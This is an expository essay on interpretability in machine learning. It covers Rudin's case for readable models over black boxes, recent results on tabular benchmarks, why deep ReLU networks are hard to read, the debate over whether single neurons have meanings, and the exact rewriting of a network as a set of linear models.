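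Breiman replied that this was an exception and that in credit rating interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a money manager who chose stocks with large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, the manager fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed them the trees. The manager said this kept the clients happy. Such a tree is a surrogate, a simple model built to imitate a complex one, and surrogates later became a standard tool of post-hoc explanation.

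### Rudin's examples

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She also objects that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains, but her argument about accuracy does not depend on that objection.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. She compares it with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS and the three rules have similar rates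 of correct and mistaken predictions.

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ is the penalty added for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules with 33% error scores 0.36 and a list of ten rules with 31% error scores 0.41, so the program chooses the shorter list for its lower score. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

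Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is weaker evidence about complex learned models than it first appears. As Rudin says, experts rather than a learning program designed it, and it might be quite readable if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts could replace a secret score with three rules. Her claim about learned models depends more on other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted new arrests about equally well.

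Credit scoring is a more direct test. In 2018 FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac, asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation. They found no difference in accuracy between black boxes and readable models on the data, and their entry won the FICO Recognition Prize.

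Readable models can also help people improve the data. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), Rudin recalls trying to predict failures in New York's power grid from messy records that went back to the 1880s. A black box suggested repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the records. Rudin reports that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, and that correcting the data improved accuracy much more. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they hold the data fixed.

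### Why noise helps simple models

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues against Breiman using his own discovery that a data set can have many good models. When it does, she argues, some of them are likely to be simple. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error is close to the lowest. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model.

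Her explanation of why the set is often large starts with noise, meaning that the features do not fully determine the outcome. Suppose that among loan applicants with identical records, 70% repay and 30% default. Any model must give all of them the same prediction, so even a complex model will be wrong about at least 30% of them. A simple rule that predicts repayment for all of them achieves this minimum.

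Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically shifts an error rate near 30% by about 1.5 percentage points, but shifts an error rate near 1% by only about 0.3 points. A very flexible model will fit chance patterns in noisy training data and do worse on new cases, so the analyst has to limit how flexible the model can be. Many of the models within that limit perform about equally well. If the Rashomon set contains a complicated curve and every curve close to it, it may well contain a smoother curve too.

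The argument requires enough noise and simple functions that can come close to the complicated ones. Breiman found many equally good trees for the same data, yet forests still beat single trees. Finding many good trees therefore does not show that any of them is as good as the best black box. The Rashomon set has to be large at the black box's level of accuracy, and even then someone has to find the simple model.

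Rudin replies that Breiman, who had linear formulas and CART trees in mind, tested the wrong simple models. A linear formula changes the predicted risk of crime by the same amount with each year of age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. CART chooses one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. When Breiman and his colleagues published CART in 1984, computers could hardly have done more, but programs can now search for the best small tree as a whole, often in seconds or minutes. Rudin says that Hoadley's scorecard was typical, not an exception.

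### Recent comparisons on tables

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) qualify the claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They say that most methods perform similarly on tabular data, where each column is a meaningful feature such as age or number of past strokes. But they accept that making a model very small almost always lowers its accuracy somewhat. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on how small a model must be to count as readable.

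The strongest readable model in recent tests is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each feature and often adds terms for selected pairs of features. The main alternatives are boosted trees, which are long sequences of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM and XGBoost are popular programs for building them.

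Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets they had selected by hand from 1,053. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. For each data set, they also calculated how much lower the best method's error was than each model's. The results below are for tuned models that combine several versions.

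| Model | Elo rating | Average reduction in error with the best method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3 |
| EBM (additive) | 1292 | 14.4 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6 |

EBM, an additive model, has overtaken the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction. But LightGBM leads EBM by 240 points, so it should beat it about four times in five. The ranking of linear models supports Rudin's view that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow, and contradicts the suggestion that logistic regression is generally hard to beat. Erickson and colleagues note that EBM had an advantage because its program did not stop at the one-hour time limit, although this affected only a small fraction of its runs.

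A win may be very narrow, so the size of the difference matters too. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) measures it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real data sets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and EBM 0.9080, a difference that would rarely matter in practice. However, EBM's average complexity on these data sets was 2,278, so it is much harder to follow than three rules that a judge could remember. The more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on average across all 40 real and synthetic data sets.

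Averages also hide large differences between problems. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms. On one of its seven data sets, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another they scored 0.358 and 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932, so most of that gap came from using a straight-line formula. On a third, the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. Finding out how much accuracy a readable model loses therefore requires testing it on the problem at hand. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

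Researchers are still narrowing the gap. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) lets a feature's curve differ between groups of cases, which closed a median of 37% of the gap between additive models and XGBoost when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting classes. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a black box to choose four pairs of features for an EBM, which then ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of numerical prediction problems. As with the hepatitis data, the black box helps find the structure, and people can then use a model without the black box.

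Meanwhile the black boxes have improved. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many other tables. They take a new table's training cases as input and predict the missing outcomes directly. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports rankings on the TabArena data sets in which the leading model of this kind, TabFM, is rated 1883 and the best version of LightGBM 1483. That gap corresponds to ten wins for every loss against LightGBM, which had itself been beating EBM. The rankings do not include EBM, but it has very probably fallen further behind the top model. It is less clear how much this matters in lending or medicine, because the ratings are based on how often a model wins and not by how much.

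### Images, speech and language

Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. A short rule about a few pixels would not identify a bird, so for these problems they look for networks whose reasoning people can partly follow.

One such network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so showing them to a user is not a post-hoc explanation. But an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, and people cannot see why two patches get a high similarity score. The model is therefore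 only partly interpretable, a distinction that Rudin and colleagues also draw.

Rudin attributes the success of deep networks here to the absence of noise, since there is no randomness in whether a picture contains a chair. This explanation fits object recognition well, but it fits language, which she puts in the same class, less well because the next word of a sentence is rarely certain. Large networks still predict that word far better than IBM's trigram counts did, because its probability depends on much more than the two words before it. When data are noisy, a simple model can match a complex one only if a simple function comes close to the best prediction, and nobody has found such a function for raw text.

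## How composing simple functions makes a network hard to read

The deep networks that do best on images and text use only elementary arithmetic, and anyone with a network's weights can print every multiplication and addition behind a prediction. Yet a neural network can be a black box even after its owner has published everything, unlike COMPAS, which was hard to examine because a company kept its formula secret. Neural networks are hard to read because of composition, which means using the output of one function as the input to the next.

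### Layers of weighted sums

Each neuron, or unit, in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Income tax often has the same shape. If people pay 20% on income above £12,000, their tax is 0.2 × ReLU(income − 12,000).

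A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs. A network with two hidden layers, meaning layers between the features and the output, computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂),

y = W₃h₂ + b₃.

Here x is the list of features, each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of constants. The first line produces one number for each neuron in the first layer, and the next line uses those numbers in place of the features. Deeper networks have more lines of the same kind.

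Without ReLU, depth would make no difference. If one layer computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies by 3 and adds 4, the result is 3(2x + 1) + 4 = 6x + 7, which is another linear formula. A hundred such layers would collapse into a single weight for each feature, and people could read the network like a logistic regression. ReLU prevents this by turning each neuron on or off depending on the input. A neuron is on when its sum is positive, in which case the sum passes through, and otherwise it is off and contributes nothing.

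As long as the same neurons stay on, ReLU leaves their sums unchanged and sets the others to zero, so the whole network equals one linear formula. A linear region is a part of the input space where one such formula holds. Researchers can calculate the formula for any one region exactly, but a network may have an enormous number of regions.

### The tent map

The tent map, a standard example in mathematics, shows how quickly the regions can multiply. It is a network with one feature and two neurons:

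T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

For x between 0 and 1/2, the neuron ReLU(x − 1/2) is off and T(x) = 2x. Above 1/2 both neurons are on, and T(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. On the interval from 0 to 1, the graph therefore has two linear pieces, which rise to a height of 1 and fall back to 0 like a tent.

Feeding the output into a second copy of the same network gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0. The second copy therefore produces a complete tent on each half, so T(T(x)) has four pieces: 4x, 2 − 4x, 4x − 2 and 4 − 4x. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so applying the map k times gives 2ᵏ, and ten layers of two neurons each give 1,024.

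A network with a single hidden layer needs far more neurons to produce a graph with 1,024 pieces. With one feature, each neuron switches on or off at a single point, and the graph can bend only at those points. The graph bends 1,023 times, so the network needs at least 1,023 neurons, about fifty times as many as the deep one. In 2015 Matus Telgarsky used the tent map to prove more generally that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of a reasonable size.

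The same economy makes the deep network hard to read. Starting from x = 0.3, ten rounds of the tent map give 0.6, then alternate between 0.8 and 0.4, ending at 0.8. Starting from 0.301, they give 0.602, 0.796, 0.408, 0.816, 0.368, 0.736, 0.528, 0.944, 0.112 and 0.224. Changing the feature by one thousandth cuts the output by almost three quarters. A tiny increase in x also lowers the output at 0.3 but raises it at 0.301. The network has only 40 weights, all of them 1, 2 or −4, but it would be very hard to see any of this from the weights without doing the calculation.

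The tent network is unusually easy to describe because its ten layers are identical, so "the tent map, ten times" is enough. A trained network's layers all have different weights, so it may not have such a short description.

### How many regions there can be

With two features, the possible inputs form a plane. Each neuron in the first layer divides the plane along a straight line and is on for inputs on one side of it. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven parts, and n lines cut it into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. A single layer of 20 neurons therefore has at most 211 linear regions.

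Guido Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014 how much more is possible with depth. Take d features and L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is a multiple of d. If M is the largest number of regions that one layer of n neurons can have, then some choice of weights gives the deep network at least

(n/d)^(d(L − 1)) × M

regions. When the 20 neurons form two layers of ten, M is 56 and the formula gives 5² × 56 = 1,400. Another layer of ten raises this to 35,000. The number of layers is in the exponent, which is why each added layer multiplies the total.

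These results are about the best possible choice of weights, and training doesn't usually find anything like it. In 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found that a straight line through the input space of a network with random starting weights crosses a number of regions roughly proportional to the number of neurons, however those neurons are arranged in layers. In their experiments, the number stayed far below the theoretical maximum during training. So the tent network is an extreme case, and the exponential bounds are a poor guide to how complicated a particular trained network is. But a number proportional to the neuron count is still large when a network has millions of neurons, and it covers only a single line through a space with thousands of dimensions.

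Most recent language models use smooth variants of ReLU, which bend gradually, so their regions have no sharp borders. Their layers still do not collapse into one linear formula, because these variants are also nonlinear.

### What makes a model hard to read

People blame several properties of networks for their opacity. Networks are large and nonlinear, they mix their features, their intermediate quantities have no names, and their weights depend on the order of the training data. A useful test from the philosophy of science is to add one of these properties to a readable model and check whether people can still read it.

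A nonlinear model can be easy to read if it is small, like a short decision tree or the tax formula, but size can make even a linear model hard to read. Suppose a program judges film reviews by adding up a weight for each word. In a short review, a reader can see that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. In a very long one, the verdict may be the sum of thousands of small contributions, and there may be no short list of words that accounts for it.

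Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two things people might mean by a readable model. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton points out that a compact neural network can be easier to simulate than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules, but large networks clearly can't be simulated in a reasonable time. The networks that won the 2012 image contest had about 60 million weights each, so a person reading one weight per second would need nearly two years without a break to read them all. Checking a single prediction would take much longer, because such a network uses many of its weights repeatedly on different parts of the image.

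But Hoadley's credit scorecard has 162 weights, also too many to hold in mind at once, and people manage by reading one characteristic at a time. They can't read a network this way because of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(smoker + asbestos − 1), where both features are 0 or 1. Its value is 1 for a smoker who has worked with asbestos and 0 for everyone else. If the network multiplies this value by 2 and adds it to a risk score, smoking adds 2 points for asbestos workers and nothing for other people, so no single number describes its effect. One interaction is easy to understand, and small trees contain several. But 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and a network can use all of them.

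Unnamed intermediate quantities also make a network hard to read. A physicist who calculates momentum from volume, density and velocity will think of volume times density as "mass", which makes the formula easier to understand. If a programmer had written the asbestos neuron by hand, it would probably have a label such as "double exposure". Training only adjusts weights to reduce the error and attaches no labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each neuron responds to, and there may be no word for it.

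Named parts of a model can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vaccinated people are more often old or ill, so if the model lacks those features, the vaccination weight also reflects their effect on risk.

The order of the training data matters when the question is why the weights have the values they do. Rosenblatt's perceptron with two weights shows this. When a case that should be positive gets a score of zero or less, the perceptron's training rule adds the case's features to the weights. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and there are two positive cases, with features (1, 2) and (2, 1). If (1, 2) comes first, the weights become (1, 2). The other case then scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and training stops. In the opposite order, the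 weights end at (2, 1). The two models classify a new case with features (1, −1) differently, because it scores −1 with weights (1, 2) and 1 with weights (2, 1).

Anyone can read either model, but nobody can explain why it has those weights without knowing the order of the training examples. IBM's trigram counts, by contrast, are the same whatever the order of the sentences. Lipton adds that training can be proved to reach a unique solution for linear models, while deep learning has no such guarantee. Most post-hoc methods deal only with how a finished model gets from its features to its output.

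On this test, models become hard to read mostly because of their size, since small models with any of the other properties remain readable. But the number of weights is a poor measure of size. The scorecard has four times as many weights as the tent network and is much easier to understand, because a reader can examine it one feature at a time.

### Questions that are hard for computers too

Composition makes some questions about a model hard to answer, even for a computer.

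Suppose a bank's model uses yes-or-no features and refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know the fewest features that would have to change for approval. For a linear model, a program can find this quickly. If the score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ and approval requires 4 points, an applicant with only x₃ = 1 is 3 points short. Changing x₁ to 1 adds 3, which is enough. In general, the program ranks the features by how much changing each would raise the score, then changes them in that order until the score is high enough.

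In a network the ranking is unreliable, because two changes that do nothing separately may reverse the decision together. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A program can check any proposed set of changes by running the network, but with 100 features there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten to change. No known method can always quickly find a set that reverses the decision, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

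A set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction if keeping those features fixed guarantees the same output, whatever values the others take. To check a proposed set for a linear model, a program gives every other feature its least favourable value and checks whether the output changes. No such shortcut works for networks in general, and 40 free binary features have about a trillion combinations to rule out. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, so some questions about a model may be hard to answer even when the model is easy to read.

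Theorems like these describe the worst case as models grow. A particular network may be easy to analyze, and search programs can often handle small ones. But the theorems explain why practical methods usually approximate, or consider only inputs close to the one being explained.

### Whether single neurons have meanings

If nobody can simulate a large network, the remaining option is to interpret its parts. Researchers have tried this since the early days of deep networks by looking for the inputs that make a neuron's value especially large. The results were clear for some neurons, but many others responded to things that seemed unrelated. A famous example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

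The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if their values can be negative as well as positive. Concept A sets the pair to (1, 0), B sets it to (−0.5, 0.87) and C sets it to (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a concept, a neuron in the next layer uses that concept's pair as its weights and then applies ReLU. If only A is present, the detector for A gives 1, while the detectors for B and C get −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. If A and B are present together, their detectors give only about 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in most sentences.

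In such a network, looking at one neuron is nearly useless, since each of the three concepts changes the first neuron's value. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) still gives this as a reason why explanations based on single neurons can fail. Many researchers responded by training another network to extract "features", here meaning combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. In one early experiment, which *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes for general readers, researchers looked for about 2,000 to 100,000 such features in a model with only 512 neurons.

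*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which researchers have observed, from superposition, a theory of why they exist. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept it represents. A reader's comment on that post gives the example of a neuron that responds both when a gas gets warmer and when two different gases mix. It looks polysemantic to someone who doesn't know about entropy, which rises in both cases. Polysemantic neurons also aren't always necessary for good performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed that very small networks could have neurons with clearer meanings and no more error if training settled on a different solution.

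The strongest challenge to the standard view came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish that view in earlier work. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the main evidence. For example, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

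Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Smaller networks in these experiments had broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. Superposition implies instead that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts together.

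For language models, the essay reports preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. It treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the tools still make mistakes. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated text. Often the next word in that text was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding words.

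The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might well count two jobs, though knowing its history would lead them to see one job with an offshoot. The percentage also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker responses the researcher includes. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the number as a broad indication.

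Other studies used measures that depend less on this kind of judgement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron studied in a related model. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would activate the neuron and which were random text. The paper found that most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that explaining a model's behaviour took no more neurons than learned features, and that about 100 neurons controlled its performance on one grammar task.

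In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* gives the example of a neuron that makes the same contribution, promoting the word "John", for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still add one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in the next.

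This evidence makes it very likely that the standard view exaggerated how unreadable neurons are. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because neurons could have recognisable meanings while much of the important information lies in their combinations. Cammarata accepts that this question is open. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

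### From readable neurons to a readable network

Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because we can know what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons do together. We can describe every neuron in the tent network completely and exactly, yet the network is still hard to predict without running it. Clancey found something similar in MYCIN, where students could read every rule and still miss the strategy.

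Anthropic (2025) describes its method as first identifying readable building blocks and then working out the circuits through which they interact. The neuron findings mostly concern the first step. The difficulty of the second depends on how many neurons take part in a prediction, and the results on that number are less encouraging than they first appear.

Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many groups of neurons. Each time the model ran, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron values, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The 92.2% figure left out one group that is always active. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

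That study applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who spent ten seconds reading a description of each of those neurons would need about a hundred eight-hour days for a single token, not counting the time to work out which neurons had influenced which.

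Many of those neurons may do routine work that a reader could skip, and answering a narrow question takes fewer of them, as the 100 neurons for the grammar task show. Factual knowledge seems to be more spread out. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

A network is still hard to read when learned features replace neurons as the units of analysis. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a readable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing how one feature affects another can produce a circuit too large to analyse. Language models also contain attention layers, which carry information from one word to another and which a description of the neurons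 does not cover.

Descriptions in words are also approximate. "Responds to the *Titanic*" leaves out how strongly the neuron responds, and a later layer may depend on that. The tent map turned a difference of 0.001 into one of 0.576 in ten steps. Trained networks are usually much less sensitive, but a small error in describing an early layer can still grow on its way to the output. An explanation that chains many descriptions therefore has to be tested against the whole network.

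Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into readable components and their interactions. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved towards work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Single neurons can be useful for such work without a full account of the network. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples.

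## Rewriting a network exactly as a set of linear models

Researchers can interpret a ReLU network one input region at a time instead of neuron by neuron, because the network is linear within each region. A program with access to the weights can replace the network with a collection of linear models, one for each region. The collection produces the same outputs as the network, so an explanation based on it is perfectly faithful. The explanation may still be of little use, because the collection can be enormous and each linear model can be hard to read.

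### Turning ReLU into a switch

For any number z, ReLU(z) equals d × z, where d is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU is nonlinear only because d depends on the input. For a given input, a program can run the network, record the value of d for each neuron, and then treat those values as constants.

Let D₁ be the table that multiplies each sum in the first hidden layer by its own d, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. A network with two hidden layers then becomes

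h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁),

h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂),

y = W₃h₂ + b₃.

These lines contain only multiplication and addition, so substituting each one into the next gives a single linear formula:

y = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃.

The product in brackets gives one weight per feature, and the other terms add up to a constant. More layers make the product longer but don't change the argument.

The list of ds, one for each neuron, is called the activation pattern. The formula holds for every input with the same pattern. These inputs form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The sides are flat because, for a given pattern, each neuron's sum is a linear formula in the features, so the inputs that make it positive all lie on one side of a straight line if there are two features, or of a flat surface if there are more.

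Two activation patterns occasionally give the same formula. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for instance, equals x whichever neuron is on. A linear region can therefore consist of several polytopes, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that this is uncommon and that the numbers of regions and polytopes are usually very similar.

### A network with two neurons

A network with two features and two neurons is enough to show what these formulas can and can't explain:

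y = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

There are four activation patterns, and each has its own formula:

| Neuron x₁ − x₂ | Neuron x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| on | on | −x₁ − 5x₂ + 3 |
| off | on | −3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 |
| off | off | 0 |

At the input (0.8, 0.1), the neurons' sums are 0.7 and −0.1, so only the first neuron is on. The formula is 2x₁ − 2x₂ and the output is 1.4. At (0.8, 0.3) the sums are 0.5 and 0.1, so both neurons are on. The formula is now −x₁ − 5x₂ + 3 and the output is 0.7.

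Both formulas are exact, but the effect of x₁ has changed sign. A small increase in x₁ raises the output at (0.8, 0.1) and lowers it at (0.8, 0.3), although the two inputs differ only by 0.2 in x₂. If these were two loan applicants, the bank could truthfully tell one that a slightly higher x₁ would help and the other that it would hurt.

The formula can also mislead when applied too far from the input. At (0.8, 0.1) it gives x₁ a weight of 2, so it predicts that raising x₁ to 1.0 will bring the output to 1.8. The network actually outputs 1.5, because the second neuron switches on once x₁ passes 0.9. A complete explanation therefore needs both the weights and the boundaries of the region where they apply, which here are x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

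In deeper networks the boundaries bend. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, work through a network with two features, two neurons in the first layer and four in the second. The first layer cuts a square of inputs along its diagonals into four triangles, and the second layer divides each triangle differently:

- Where both first-layer neurons are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so the output is constant and the triangle stays whole.
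- Where both are on, the second layer's four neurons draw four lines in different directions, which make 11 pieces.
- In each of the other two triangles, only one neuron passes anything on. The four lines are then parallel and make five strips.

The total is 1 + 11 + 5 + 5 = 22 pieces. Six neurons have 64 conceivable on-off patterns, so about two thirds of them never occur.

### OpenBox

The first well-known program for explaining networks this way was OpenBox, which Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) presented in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* as an alternative to approximate explanations. OpenBox runs the network on each training case and records the activation pattern, rather than trying to list every possible pattern. If the pattern is new, the program multiplies out the layers and stores the resulting formula with the inequalities that mark the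 boundaries of its polytope. If a later case falls in a polytope that no training case occupied, the program can add that polytope then.

Chu and colleagues first tried OpenBox on 20,000 points in a plane, using a network with 22 hidden neurons. Each neuron can be on or off, which gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible combinations, but the points produced only 266. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the strong dependence of later neurons on earlier ones. But geometry explains much of it. The hidden layers had 4, 16 and 2 neurons, and layers of those sizes can divide a plane into at most 11 × 137 × 4 = 6,028 pieces. The limit is much higher for data with more features.

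The other tests used greyscale pictures of clothing, each with 784 pixels. One network with ten hidden neurons distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another distinguished coats from pullovers. The training images fell into 78 of the 1,024 patterns for the first task and 23 for the second. The researchers compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. LIME was too slow to process all the test images in 24 hours, so they used 600 for each task.

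OpenBox's formulas matched the networks' predictions on every image, which was certain in advance because each formula is the network's own calculation written differently. LIME's linear models were slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1.

Chu and colleagues also checked whether similar images received similar explanations. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the image and its nearest neighbour identical pixel weights, because both lay in the same polytope. LIME's explanations for neighbouring images were consistently less similar than OpenBox's.

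Weights that described the network faithfully were not always easy to read. On images of coats and pullovers, the network classified 86.8% of the test set correctly, and logistic regression 83.9%. The logistic regression's weights highlighted recognisable parts, such as a coat's collar and a pullover's shoulders. The network's weights showed more detail, but the authors concede that these weights were cluttered and might be hard to understand.

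To fix this, they retrained the network under constraints that ruled out negative weights and pushed many others to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, at 86.7%, and the weights now clearly showed collars and shoulders. But this replaces the model with a more readable one, as Rudin recommends, rather than explaining the original.

The constrained network was also almost a single linear model. One polytope contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its formula classified 89.4% of these correctly, or about 7,040. The study's logistic regression, also a linear model, classified only about 6,780 of all 8,000 images correctly. A better-fitted linear model could therefore have beaten the logistic regression, and most of the constrained network's lead on the training images came from one formula rather than from having many regions.

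The most informative comparison with LIME used these constrained networks. The researchers set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and ran the network again. For the same number of pixels, those chosen by OpenBox changed the predicted probability more on average and reversed more predictions than those chosen by LIME. Setting pixels to zero can easily move an image into another polytope, so the algebra doesn't guarantee this result. The result suggests that exact local weights can be useful somewhat beyond their own region, at least in networks this small.

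### Recovering the formula from outputs alone

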